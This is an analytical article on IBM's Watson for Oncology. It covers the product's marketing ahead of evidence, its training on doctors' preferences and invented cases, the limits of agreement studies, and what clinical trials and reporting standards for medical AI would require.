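# Lessons of IBM Watson for Oncology for medical AI: marketing, validation and regulation

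## What Watson for Oncology was and how IBM sold it

Watson for Oncology was a program that recommended treatments for cancer patients. It was a type of clinical decision support software, which uses information about a patient to advise health professionals on diagnosis or treatment. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained the program. IBM sold it to hospitals from about 2014, with the most sales in Asia, and shelved it around the end of 2020. No clinical trial had shown by then that it helped patients.

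The name came from a quiz show. In February 2011 an IBM computer called Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two strongest players of the American programme *Jeopardy!*, in front of some 15 million viewers, by the count in IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*. The next day IBM was advertising that it was already exploring uses in health care, finance and law. David Ferrucci, the scientist behind the machine, had warned colleagues to be careful what they promised. Watson picked out word patterns and predicted answers to trivia questions, he explained, and might well fail a second-grade reading test. "It wasn't the marketing message," he recalled to the New York Times reporter Steve Lohr (2021), in *What Ever Happened to IBM’s Watson?*. (Language models, the AI systems trained on large amounts of text that now answer questions in ordinary language, came years later.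 Watson was a much narrower kind of machine.)

Customers wanted their own Watson, but IBM had little to sell them. Its executives chose health care, which Ginni Rometty, then chief executive, called "our moon shot", and started with cancer. In March 2012 IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering announced that they would build an "outcome and evidence-based decision support system" by combining Watson's language processing with the hospital's knowledge and case histories. The schedule was quick. According to the press release, carried by the business news site Zawya (2012), the partners would begin with lung, breast and prostate cancer, run pilots late that year and distribute the system more widely in late 2013. They gave a good reason for the project. Mark Kris, the lung cancer specialist who later led the training, pointed out that 85% of cancer patients are treated outside specialised centres,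 where new findings can take years to arrive.

### What a user did and saw

The fullest account of the product in use is *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* (Ross and Swetlitz, 2017), an investigation for the medical news site STAT. It came out in September 2017, but the end line of the Scientific American reprint wrongly gives the year as 2016.

At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details. When she clicked "Ask Watson", the program returned a list of treatments in three colours: green for the top recommendation, orange for alternatives and red for treatments it did not recommend. A doctor could click on a treatment to see medical studies that supported it, according to Scientific American's *Can a Supercomputer Suggest the Best Cancer Treatment?* (2016). Some hospitals connected the program to their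 electronic records so that staff did not have to type in the details. Amit Rauthan, an oncologist at Manipal Hospital in Bangalore, said that getting an opinion there took a few seconds and a few clicks.

Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought, and sometimes paid consulting fees. Linking the program to medical records was expensive.

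### Where the advice came from

The recommendations were the judgements of Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors. The hospital's oncologists gave the system a description of a patient and then told it the correct treatment. Ross and Swetlitz sat in on a session about bladder cancer with five IBM engineers and three oncologists. The group discussed what the program should recommend when a cancer has persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cures such patients. The other option was more chemotherapy, combined with radiation. "You don't know if something should be in green without evidence," said Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist. They worked through the scenarios anyway, because the task required answers.

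Daniela Hernandez and Ted Greenwald covered the same process for the Wall Street Journal in August 2018, in an article that the blogger Jonathan Low (2018) reposted as *For IBM, the Right Watson Strategy Is Far From Elementary*. They reported that the doctors also ranked features of a medical history, such as the tumour's location, and studies of each therapy. In their account, too, engineers tuned the output until it agreed with the doctors.

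Watson searched the medical literature when a user asked for advice, but the search only supplied supporting reading and did not choose the treatment. IBM nevertheless often cited how much literature Watson covered. When Manipal signed up in late 2015, the announcement, as it appears in The Cancer Letter's *Manipal Hospitals to use IBM Watson technology* (2015), described Watson as "ingesting" nearly 15 million pages, including more than 200 textbooks and 300 journals. In a speech covered by Healthcare Innovation's *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty* (2016), Rometty cited both 300 medical publications and 14,000 hours of curated data from Memorial Sloan Kettering. Only the 14,000 hours, presumably the training work, had much bearing on which treatment Watson recommended.

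Kris told STAT in 2016 that the program was also not learning from patients' results, and that learning from them was "the ultimate goal", which was still years away. The product IBM was by then selling never included the "outcome" half of the 2012 promise.

The partners had also promised a detailed record of the evidence behind each recommendation, but Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, found that the evidence did not always fit the patient. For some patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, the program recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy that Kang normally used only when the cancer had spread there. The study it attached as evidence was about patients whose cancer had spread to the nodes. Kang had no way to find out why the program had picked that drug for a patient whose cancer had not.

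### What IBM claimed

An IBM sales representative said that Watson for Oncology could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care. Ross and Swetlitz found that it created no new knowledge, and they compared it to the Mechanical Turk, the eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. The comparison is a bit unfair, since IBM was proud of Memorial Sloan Kettering and named it in press releases. But customers could easily miss how much of Watson's answer came from the cancer center.

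Deborah DiSanzo, who ran IBM's Watson Health division, denied that training by a single hospital biased the system, saying, "The bias is taken out by the sheer amount of data we have." IBM later said that she had meant Watson in general. The statement was wrong for Watson for Oncology, because adding articles to its library could not dilute preferences that doctors had entered by hand. The trainers at Memorial Sloan Kettering did not deny the bias. Andrew Seidman, a leading trainer, called it "very unapologetic" and defended it as the product of vast experience. Buyers abroad also encountered the bias. Oncologists at a Danish hospital dropped the project after finding that they seldom agreed with Watson's advice, and researchers in South Korea reported that the national insurance system did not cover the treatment Watson recommended most often for breast cancer.

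Some customers misunderstood the program. K. Adam Lee, medical director of thoracic oncology at Jupiter, said he and his colleagues told patients it was like "a worldwide consultation". Robert Garrett, chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group, mistakenly believed that its database recorded how clinicians around the world treat colon cancer and which treatments had worked best.

Most of this evidence comes from interviews, which are good evidence for these particular points. A medical director's statement that he tells patients the advice is worldwide is enough to show that patients were hearing that. The evidence for where the recommendations came from is stronger still, because the trainers described the process themselves and reporters watched them at work. But a few dozen interviews with people the reporters chose can't show how often the advice was wrong or whether patients lived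 longer.

Relying on people's memories is also a problem. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, told Lohr that he had recommended narrow demonstrations, such as predicting who would react badly to a particular drug, instead of cancer treatment advice. "I was told I didn't understand," he said. In the 2012 press release, Kohn called cancer care "exactly the type of grand challenge IBM Watson can help address". Both statements may be honest, since people do approve quotations for their employers, but a reader who had only the later interview would not guess that he had made the earlier one.

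### The MD Anderson project

Critics of Watson for Oncology often cite the failure of a different product, the Oncology Expert Advisor. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston worked on it with IBM from 2012. It was supposed to read patients' records and the research literature and recommend treatments. The hospital spent $62.1 million. University of Texas auditors concluded that it had skirted the university system's purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017). Partway through, MD Anderson switched to a new electronic record system, and Watson could not access the patient data. Lynda Chin, who led the project, told STAT that teaching a machine to read a medical record was "a lot harder than anyone thought". The project ended without the system going into use.

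In a statement to Forbes that Best Practice AI quotes, IBM maintained that the work was a success and that MD Anderson could probably have deployed it. Joel Selanikio argues in *The Shaming of Watson* that the software was the one thing the auditors did not fault. Hospital staff had told them that its accuracy was near 90 percent in an internal pilot on lung cancer. That is true, but the staff also said that the system needed significant updating before any further testing, and the auditors were reviewing contracts, not testing software. The affair is decent evidence about how hospitals buy technology and how hard it is to connect to their records, but it is little evidence about Watson for Oncology, which IBM built separately with another hospital.

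### How far it spread, and its end

In late 2016, IBM said in its blog post *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care* that more than 30 hospitals were using Watson for Oncology. By September 2017 more than 50 had agreements to use it, only two of them in the United States. After nearly six years of work, the program covered seven cancers, listed by BioWorld as breast, lung, colorectal, cervical, ovarian, gastric and prostate. IBM executives said that it would offer treatment guidance for 12 cancers by the end of the year, and that those 12 made up 80 percent of the world's cases. Rometty made a broader claim on CNBC that June, saying that Watson would diagnose as well as treat most of the causes behind 80 percent of cancer worldwide, as Hernandez and Greenwald later reported.

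In the summer of 2018, IBM senior vice president John Kelly gave 230 as the total number of hospitals using three IBM cancer tools, including Watson for Oncology, in a statement reproduced in Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories* (2018). People usually quote that figure for Watson for Oncology alone, but the number using it was presumably lower. Memorial Sloan Kettering did not use the program to care for its own patients. By that August, Hernandez and Greenwald reported, more than a dozen IBM clients and partners had halted or shrunk their Watson cancer projects.

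IBM shelved Watson for Oncology. It also discontinued a sister product, Watson for Genomics, at the end of 2020. On 21 January 2022, IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Their joint announcement lists insurance-claims data, drug information and imaging software, but no cancer treatment adviser (Francisco Partners, 2022). The price was reportedly more than $1 billion, and IBM kept the core Watson technology, according to *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* (Ridley, 2022).

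### Marketing ahead of evidence

Complaints about hype were in circulation before there was much reporting to back them. In May 2017 the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said on television that "Watson is a joke", and mocked IBM for naming it after a Sherlock Holmes character, as Darrow (2017), in *Has IBM Watson’s AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?*, recounts. (IBM had named it after the company's founder.)

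The cancer surgeon David Gorski (2017), in *IBM's Watson versus cancer*, made a better case that September. He argued that IBM had promoted the product before it was ready, and that its evidence was mostly that the program agreed with doctors, which he called "mighty thin gruel" after such grand claims. Nearly all oncologists can produce a standard treatment plan. He also pointed out that Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors both supplied the recommendations and chose much of the literature that appeared beside them. Doctors tend to pick papers that support what they already do, so a user who checked the advice against those papers was still relying partly on the judgment of the doctors who gave it.

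Hernandez and Greenwald added the commercial side in 2018, after STAT had reported on internal documents with examples of "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. They noted that no published research showed Watson improving patients' outcomes, and that one early adviser, Herbert Chase of Columbia University, had withdrawn because the marketing disappointed him. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told an interviewer that IBM "came in with marketing first, product second", as quoted by Healthcare Weekly. Eliza Strickland, in an April 2019 article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, excerpted in ArnoldIT's *IEEE Spectrum Embraces Business Analysis* (2019), puts more of the blame on a mismatch between how machines learn and how doctors work. If she is right, more modest advertising would have spared IBM some embarrassment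 but would not have made the product much more useful.

Selanikio concedes that Watson for Oncology was overhyped but thinks this is the only valid criticism. He argues that most of the doctors who used the program seemed to find it useful, and that a machine that usually recommends the same treatment as a highly trained oncologist is a "miracle of technology", even if reporters find it dull. He also agrees that the product, which was already on sale, needed far more clinical validation.

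At Manipal Hospitals in India, S.P. Somashekhar and colleagues ran 638 breast cancer cases through the program. It took a median of 40 seconds to take in the data and return a recommendation, compared with an average of 20 minutes by hand, which fell to about 12 with practice, ecancer (2016) reported. Somashekhar valued the speed because the hospital's tumour board, the meeting of specialists who decide together how to treat a patient, had to leave five cases undiscussed for every one it took up. The time saved depends, though, on how patient data gets into the program. Jupiter's committee looked at 10 to 15 cases a week in 2018. If its nurse still spent 90 minutes typing in the data, that added six to nine minutes a case.

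Manipal's later practice weakens the defence. The hospital stopped running every patient through the program because its advice usually matched the doctors' own, and kept it for difficult cases, about 30% of patients. The advice influenced care in 9% of those cases, or fewer than 3 in every 100 cancer patients. IBM said that the number of Manipal patients using Watson had held steady. Doctors elsewhere described benefits that can't be measured in time saved. At Gachon University Gil Medical Center in South Korea, where patients sat in a room with five doctors and the program on a large screen, Uhn Lee said that junior doctors could now challenge their seniors with survival rates on display.

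All of these hospitals had oncologists. Andrew Norden, a deputy health chief at IBM, argued in Becker's Hospital Review's *Can AI improve cancer care in remote areas?* that such a tool could help generalists most, because they cannot keep up with the research on every cancer. The closest thing to a test of his argument was UB Songdo Hospital in the capital of Mongolia, which followed the program's suggestions nearly 100 percent of the time. It had no cancer specialists to notice if some of the advice was wrong for Mongolian patients. Nan Chen, who ran the Watson programme at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand, told Ross and Swetlitz that UB Songdo's patients were getting top-level expertise in place of care from doctors with little or no cancer training. He may well have been right, but he offered no figures on how the patients fared, and his company was the majority owner of UB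 Songdo.

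## How it was trained and tested: invented cases and agreement studies

In June and July 2017 Andrew Norden, IBM's deputy health chief, gave two internal presentations that were much more critical of the program than anything IBM was telling customers. Most of what the public knows about them comes from STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), whose reporters saw parts of both slide decks. Norden wrote that the program's advice was "often inaccurate" and largely blamed its training.

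By his account, one or two doctors had trained the program for each type of cancer, using patients they had made up. The number of invented cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and nobody had asked a statistician how many the program needed. Some of its advice differed from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), which many oncologists treat as the standard reference. A doctor at Jupiter, the Florida hospital, had told IBM that the hospital bought the program "for marketing" and could not use it for most cases.

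IBM had described the training differently. Its product information from February 2017 mentioned "thousands of historical cases", and in 2018 John Kelly said that Watson had taken in all of Memorial Sloan Kettering's past patients and their results. The hospital said that the trainers had started with real past cases in 2014, and that IBM then decided invented ones would work better. The trainers may still have used some real cases, since the 2017 investigation that Scientific American reprinted mentions plans to reinforce the bladder cancer training with them. But nobody involved in the training gave an account like Kelly's.

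Norden was not a neutral witness. He left IBM that August for Cota, a company that analyses real patients' records, and he had suggested in the slides that working with Cota could help fix the program. Still, IBM could easily have corrected the case counts if they were wrong. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) reports that IBM called the story "not an accurate or timely representation". The company pointed to 11 software releases in the past year, some of which added national guidelines, but offered no other case numbers.

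### The patient with severe bleeding

The best-known example from the slides is a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. The program recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab, a drug that can cause fatal haemorrhage and carries a prominent warning against use in patients with serious bleeding.

He was probably not a real patient. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed that the recommendation came from IBM's testing of the system and that no real patient received it. This is the hospital's belief rather than a documented fact, but no one has produced evidence against it. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* extends the hospital's statement to all the unsafe recommendations in the slides, whereas in STAT's report it covers only this one.

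STAT's reporters found no mention in the documents of any patient being harmed, and Morris turned that into a flat statement that no patients were harmed. Nobody has reported harm, but neither IBM nor the hospital described any systematic effort to look for it.

In another alarming report, Leif Panduro Jensen, who ran the cancer centre at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, said his staff had seen the program suggest drugs that a patient must never be given again because they would be fatal (The Copenhagen Post, *Computer system could kill rather than cure, doctors warn*, 2017).

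### Invented patients, few cases and doctors' preferences

The made-up patients were arguably the least of the program's problems, though many people who read about the slides concluded that they were the scandal. Jana Eggers, who runs another AI company, asked, "Why do you do that when you have the real people?" There are decent answers to her question.

Invented cases do harm when they differ from the patients the program is later used for. Made-up patients are likely to be tidy, with complete test results and one disease at a time. A program trained on them may do badly with a frail 80-year-old whose scan is missing, and nobody will notice if the test cases are invented too. But Memorial Sloan Kettering had a point when it argued that old records reflect old standards of care, and that invented cases can cover treatments its doctors seldom chose. They are also the obvious way to cover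 rare dangers, because a doctor can invent a lung cancer patient with severe bleeding in a few minutes but might wait a long time to see a real one. If the hospital is right about the 65-year-old, a test outside patient care exposed the error. So invented cases are legitimate for filling gaps and for safety tests, as long as the final test uses real patients and someone checks that the invented ones resemble them. Jonathan Chen of Stanford told STAT that he would want to see such a check, but nobody has published one.

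Having too few cases is a different problem, and would be just as bad with real patients, because the program's advice then depends on which examples its trainers happened to include. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient allow 1,024 combinations, so 106 ovarian cancer cases could cover about a tenth of them at best. That overstates the difficulty somewhat, because many combinations never occur or make no difference to treatment. Norden's remedy was to add cases, with statisticians helping to set the minimum number.

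The labels, meaning the answers that trainers attach to the examples, were the doctors' preferences rather than patients' outcomes, and more cases would not have changed that. A program trained on a million cases labelled this way would imitate those doctors very well, including their mistakes. Using real patients' records would not help if the label were still the doctor's choice. Watson also learned from only a few doctors. Nigam Shah, also at Stanford, complained that customers thought they were getting the whole hospital's consensus when they were getting a small group's.

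Norden also suggested basing the advice on standard guidelines, adapted to each country, and labelling the hospital's own approaches as its own. That would at least have replaced the judgement of one or two doctors with that of a large panel.

Learning from outcomes is harder than the critics made it sound, though, because doctors choose different treatments for sicker patients. A program that simply learned which treatments came before long survival would partly be learning which treatments doctors give to patients who would have done well anyway.

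### What counts as agreement

Nearly all the published research on Watson for Oncology measures how often it agreed with doctors. In the usual retrospective study, researchers take patients whose doctors have already chosen a treatment, enter their details into the program and count how often its advice matches the doctors' choice. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies of software that advises on cancer treatment, 26 of them on Watson for Oncology.

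The agreement rate depends heavily on what the researchers count as agreement. In a study of 1,301 Chinese breast cancer patients, the doctors' choice was one of the program's "recommended" treatments 25.1% of the time. When the researchers also counted treatments listed "for consideration", the rate was 69.4%. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) reports rates of 41.5% and 87.7% under the same two definitions for 65 patients with advanced gastric cancer at Gachon University Gil Medical Center. The broader definition has an honest use, since a doctor may well want to know whether a plan is acceptable at all. But a program that lists more options will score higher on it, and a hospital executive who hears "agrees with doctors 88% of the time" probably doesn't realize that the figure counts a match with any of several listed treatments.

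The mix of patients matters about as much. Among those 1,301 patients, *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a 2023 meta-analysis, found 51% agreement on chemotherapy after surgery in stage I cancer and 92% in stage III. Agreement on chemotherapy before surgery was 97%.

Agreement rates also depend on which patients researchers leave out. In *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020) found 54.5% agreement in 235 gastric cancer patients in Qingdao, China. They had excluded 63 others because the program did not cover their cases. Counting those 63 as failures would lower the rate to 43%. But 55 of the mismatches were patients on one chemotherapy combination, S-1 with oxaliplatin, which the program did not offer. The researchers calculated that agreement would have been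 77.9% if it had. Depending on how it treated these two groups, the hospital could have defended a rate as low as 43% or as high as 78%.

*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients. Wu and colleagues decided that the studies were too different to pool, which seems right, because an average is not very useful with this much variation.

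### From 93% in India to 33% in Denmark

IBM's preferred figure came from Manipal in India, where the program agreed with the tumour board in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. The board's choice matched a treatment the program labelled "recommended" in only 62% of cases. IBM reported in 2016 that the overall agreement rate had been 73% before the board reconsidered some cases. A second look was reasonable because some of the decisions were two years old and treatment had since changed. But the board reconsidered only the cases that did not match, so the rate could only go up. Doctors might also have changed their minds about some of the matches if they had reviewed those too.

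Enrico Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, objected that the study also left out certain breast cancers, and that staff at one hospital had picked out the data in the form the program needed. Norden, a co-author of the study, had told IBM's managers the previous summer that the company's agreement studies were "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". He also warned that a rigorous study of a product already on sale "could be embarrassing at best".

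In a Danish test on 31 patients, the program agreed with the doctors in about 33% of cases. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 50%. The Copenhagen Post reported that at least a third of the suggestions were completely wrong. Up to a third were therefore somewhere in between, and a broader definition of agreement might have included them. The completely wrong suggestions are more worrying, and they would count as disagreements under any definition. Jensen had suggested that IBM add the newest European methods and repeat the test, but this did not seem to fit the company's plans.

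The Danish test was never published as a study, and Wu and colleagues suspect that other poor results also went unpublished. According to the investigation in Scientific American, every study but one as of September 2017 came from a paying customer, had IBM staff among its authors, or both.

Agreement can also fall sharply without any change to the software. In South Korea, researchers compared the program's recommendations with doctors' choices for 656 patients with colorectal cancer. For patients whose cancer had spread, the two agreed 64.2% of the time before the national insurance system began paying for newer biologic drugs, and 20.3% of the time afterwards. The doctors had switched to the new drugs, while the program still preferred the older chemotherapy. The 64.2% therefore seems to overstate how good the program's advice was, since doctors had presumably matched it partly because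 their patients could not afford anything better. Mark Kris, the lead trainer, admitted that keeping the program up to date had "been a struggle". The opposite problem could occur in China, where about 40% of the disagreements in one study of metastatic breast cancer arose because the program recommended drugs that the country had not yet approved.

Wu and colleagues' review is the best summary of this research, but both ends of the agreement range in its text, 23.2% to 95.83%, need careful reading. The top figure comes from 24 ovarian cancer patients in a Chinese study. The review's own table lists 11.9% agreement for gastric cancer in that same study (5 of 42 patients), about half the minimum given in the text.

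They also describe the program's knowledge as coming primarily from NCCN guidelines, along with Memorial Sloan Kettering's expertise. Norden and the trainers instead named the hospital's doctors as the main source. Another study in the review's table supports their account. In that study of 1,977 Chinese breast cancer patients, doctors attributed a third of their disagreements with the program to its inconsistency with NCCN guidelines. Describing the guidelines as the primary source may be more accurate for later versions, after IBM added national guidelines for some cancers.

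### Why agreement cannot show improvement

If the program had picked a better treatment than Manipal's tumour board, the researchers would have counted a mismatch. A perfect score would mean that the program chose what the doctors were already choosing, including their mistakes. A low score is also hard to interpret because, as one Chinese study quoted by The Hospitalist cautioned, disagreement does not show which treatment is correct. Vincent The, whose Dutch company was helping IBM bring the program to hospitals in the Netherlands, told STAT that he wasn't interested in agreement and wanted to know "whether the system will challenge us in our thinking".

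Agreement is some evidence for a more modest claim, that the program could stand in for specialists where there are none. Even then, it helps only if the patients and available drugs are similar, and the Korean result shows how easily they can differ. A more informative test would take the cases where the program and the doctors disagree and ask other specialists to choose between the two plans without knowing who made each. Bumrungrad hospital in Thailand ran a small test along these lines, and the judges preferred the program's plan about as often as the doctors'. That result is more useful than the 93% agreement figure, although it still rests on opinion rather than patient outcomes.

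### Doctors who changed their minds

*Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) looked at what happens when doctors see the program's advice. Three breast cancer specialists and ten oncologists who treated other cancers, all in New Jersey, were given descriptions of 88 breast cancer patients. They chose treatments, saw the program's options together with Cota's data on similar patients, and chose again.

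Before seeing the program's advice, the specialists picked a treatment it rated acceptable 89.7% of the time, compared with 88.5% afterward. The non-specialists' rate rose from 75.5% to 95.3%. The researchers, who included IBM and Cota staff, concluded that the program had improved the non-specialists' decisions.

The program may have helped the non-specialists, since a lung cancer doctor can learn from a good breast cancer plan with the evidence attached. But the study measured agreement with the program, so a doctor who simply copied its recommendations would have scored 100%. The non-specialists also ended up closer to the program than the specialists were, which is a bit suspicious. In seven of the 88 cases, at least two specialists disagreed with the program. In one of these, it recommended chemotherapy for a 77-year-old woman with a small early tumour, while two specialists chose hormone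 treatment, so a non-specialist who followed the program would have moved away from the specialists' choice.

To separate learning from undue deference, researchers have to make some of the advice wrong on purpose. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment with software for diagnosing wound-healing problems in which half of the suggestions were deliberately incorrect. Less experienced clinicians were more likely to accept these incorrect suggestions. Less experienced clinicians also changed their decisions the most in New Jersey.

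### Did matched patients live longer?

A few studies seem to offer evidence about patient outcomes, which agreement rates don't measure. In Qingdao, Tian and colleagues found that gastric cancer patients whose treatment matched the program's advice survived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. Two studies of colorectal cancer also found better survival among patients whose treatment matched the advice.

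A gap like this can appear even if the advice is worthless. In an invented example with 100 early-stage and 100 late-stage patients, the program's advice matches the doctors' for 90 of the early-stage patients and 30 of the late-stage ones. Survival is 90% in the early stage and 20% in the late stage, whatever the advice.

| Invented example | Early-stage patients (survivors) | Late-stage patients (survivors) | Overall survival |
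|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment matched the advice | 90 (81) | 30 (6) | 87 of 120, or 72.5% |
| Treatment did not match | 10 (9) | 70 (14) | 23 of 80, or about 29% |

Matched patients do far better, and the software did nothing. They were simply more likely to have early cancer. Statisticians call this confounding.

The Qingdao patients show the same pattern in a milder form. Agreement was 77% in stage I, 74% in stage II, 52.5% in stage III and 48% in stage IV. But stage does not explain most of the difference in death rates between matched and unmatched patients. Before any adjustment, matched patients died at 0.312 times the rate of unmatched ones. (The abstract presents this as the adjusted figure, but the paper's table shows that it is not.) After adjustment for stage and two features of the tumour, the ratio was still 0.374. Within stage IV alone, there was no significant difference.

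There are other reasons to doubt that the software's advice caused the gap in survival. Doctors had treated all these patients before anyone entered their details into the program, so it cannot have helped or harmed them. At most, the study could show that the treatments the software favoured work better. But about half of the unmatched patients, 55 of 107, received S-1 with oxaliplatin, which the study describes as similarly safe and effective. If that is right, the treatment should not have made those patients die sooner, and an unmeasured difference between the groups is a likelier explanation for much of the gap.

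## The missing clinical trials and how medical AI is tested now

IBM never ran a clinical trial of Watson for Oncology, and in 2017 Andrew Norden argued that it had not needed one. "Has there ever been a randomized trial of parachutes for paratroopers?" he asked reporters, in an investigation that Scientific American reprinted. He pointed out that doctors accept many practices that no randomised trial supports, and he called bringing the best information to medical decisions "a no-brainer".

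Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, thought companies should have to prove a product like Watson safe and effective before hospitals use it. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean venture capitalist who had written a book on AI in health care, said IBM was unlikely to run a trial voluntarily because regulators in South Korea and the United States did not require one and hospitals were already using the program. If a trial showed only a marginal benefit, he said, it would be "really bad news to the whole IBM".

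### Was Watson like a parachute?

Parachutes don't need a clinical trial because almost everyone who jumps from a plane without one dies, and a benefit that large is obvious without a comparison group. The same reasoning would apply to Watson only if patients whose doctors used it did so much better than others that neither luck nor a healthier mix of patients could explain the difference.

Doctors were never likely to notice whether Watson improved survival, because it mostly recommended what they were going to do anyway. In a study of 1,977 Chinese breast cancer patients, doctors changed their decision in only 5% of cases after seeing the program's options, according to *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*. Even if each of those changes raised the patient's chance of surviving five years by ten percentage points, which is a generous assumption, survival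 among all the patients would rise by only half a point, say from 80% to 80.5%.

A trial could detect a difference of half a percentage point in survival, but it would have to be very large. A common rule of thumb puts the number of patients needed in each group at 16 × p(1 − p) / d², where p is the survival rate and d is the difference to detect. With a survival rate of 80%, that is 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.005², or about 102,000.

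Norden had also told IBM colleagues that summer how often the advice was wrong, and advice that is often wrong needs testing.

Nor does giving doctors more advice always help. In a trial reported in HealthDay's *Clinical Decision Support System Does Not Improve CKD Outcomes* (2026), Xizi Zheng and colleagues in Beijing randomised 30 primary care centres with 3,390 kidney disease patients. Over the first six months, the centres with advice software did no better than the others, either in what doctors did or in how patients fared. (Kidney specialists had trained the doctors in both groups, so the software may have had little left to add.)

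Norden had a point, though. Medicine could not function if every practice needed a randomised trial, and few companies could afford one with 200,000 patients. But Ossorio's rule seems right for a product that costs up to $1,000 a patient and whose mistakes can kill, as long as regulators would accept evidence short of proof that patients live longer.

### Designing the trial

The simplest design would randomly choose the patients for whom doctors see Watson's advice. But doctors learn from the advice, and one who starts using a new drug because of it may well also give that drug to patients in the comparison group. Randomising doctors instead solves this if they work alone, but cancer specialists often decide together in tumour boards, so a Watson trial would probably have had to randomise whole hospitals.

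Patients at the same hospital tend to resemble one another, so each additional patient adds less information. Statisticians therefore multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients in each cluster and ρ measures how alike those patients are. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised Kenyan clinicians with about 90 patients each and assumed a multiplier of 1.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.006. With the same ρ and 500 patients per hospital, the multiplier would be nearly 4.

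Trials should compare hospitals that use Watson with hospitals that have the same guidelines but no Watson. Adding a third group with a much simpler tool, such as a decision tree, would be even better, because there is little reason to pay for Watson if the simpler tool does as well. Wu and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines at French breast cancer tumour boards rose from 79.2% to 93.4% after the boards began using OncoDoc2, a program that takes doctors through a published guideline as a series of questions. Other changes at those hospitals may explain part of the rise.

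The choice of outcome is harder. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the trade-off: researchers can more easily credit the software with some results, while results such as deaths matter more to patients but have many other causes. For Watson, the main candidates were:

- **Survival** matters most to patients, but takes years to measure and needs enormous numbers.
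- **Toxicity**, such as hospital admissions for side effects, shows up within months. It would also catch mistakes like giving bevacizumab to a man who is bleeding.
- **Guideline adherence** is cheap to measure, but a program built on a guideline will raise it almost automatically. It is also no benefit to patients who can't get the drugs.
- **Time** is easy to measure, provided that researchers count the nurse's typing.

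Philip Payne, chief health AI officer at BJC HealthCare and WashU Medicine, told a conference that "Outcomes are everything" and warned against relying on process measures just because they are available (Kayser, 2026, *AI Chief*). He is right that outcomes matter most, but very few trials would be run if survival were the only outcome that counted. Researchers could reasonably have used serious toxicity as the main outcome in a trial of Watson and followed survival for some years afterwards.

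IBM could also have run a much smaller trial. Researchers would have enrolled only patients for whom the program and the tumour board chose different plans and the board considered both acceptable, then assigned one of the two plans at random. If the program's plan raised survival from 80% to 90%, the trial would have needed about 200 patients in each group, by the same rule of thumb. It would have tested the program's judgement, not its effect on doctors. It would also have excluded the most dangerous recommendations, since no board would accept them, so IBM would have needed a separate safety test for those.

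Software updates would have complicated any of these trials. At IBM's pace of 11 releases a year, a five-year trial could easily have run through 50 versions. Freezing the program would be worse, because guidelines can change during a trial and no ethical trial could keep recommending the old treatment. Mark Kris recalled that the guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had changed within a week of a single conference presentation. The practical solution is to set the rules for updates in advance, record which version was used for each patient, and accept that the trial tests how the program is maintained as well as the program itself.

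### Reporting standards

Researchers now have agreed standards for reporting clinical tests of medical AI. DECIDE-AI is for the first small studies with real patients (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022, *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*). CONSORT-AI is for randomised trials (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*).

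DECIDE-AI covers safety and how staff work with the software. CONSORT-AI covers the skills users need, their interaction with the system, and the analysis of its errors, as *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* explains. The experts behind DECIDE-AI also considered updates, but they disagreed about changing a system in the middle of a study and left the issue out of their recommendations, according to *New Reporting Guidelines for Healthcare AIs Released*.

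Both standards came too late to have much effect on Watson. They also cover only what researchers should report about a study and do not require a company to run one. But an early study of Watson that met them would have had to describe the program's errors, which most of the agreement studies reported only as a percentage.

### The Swedish mammography trial

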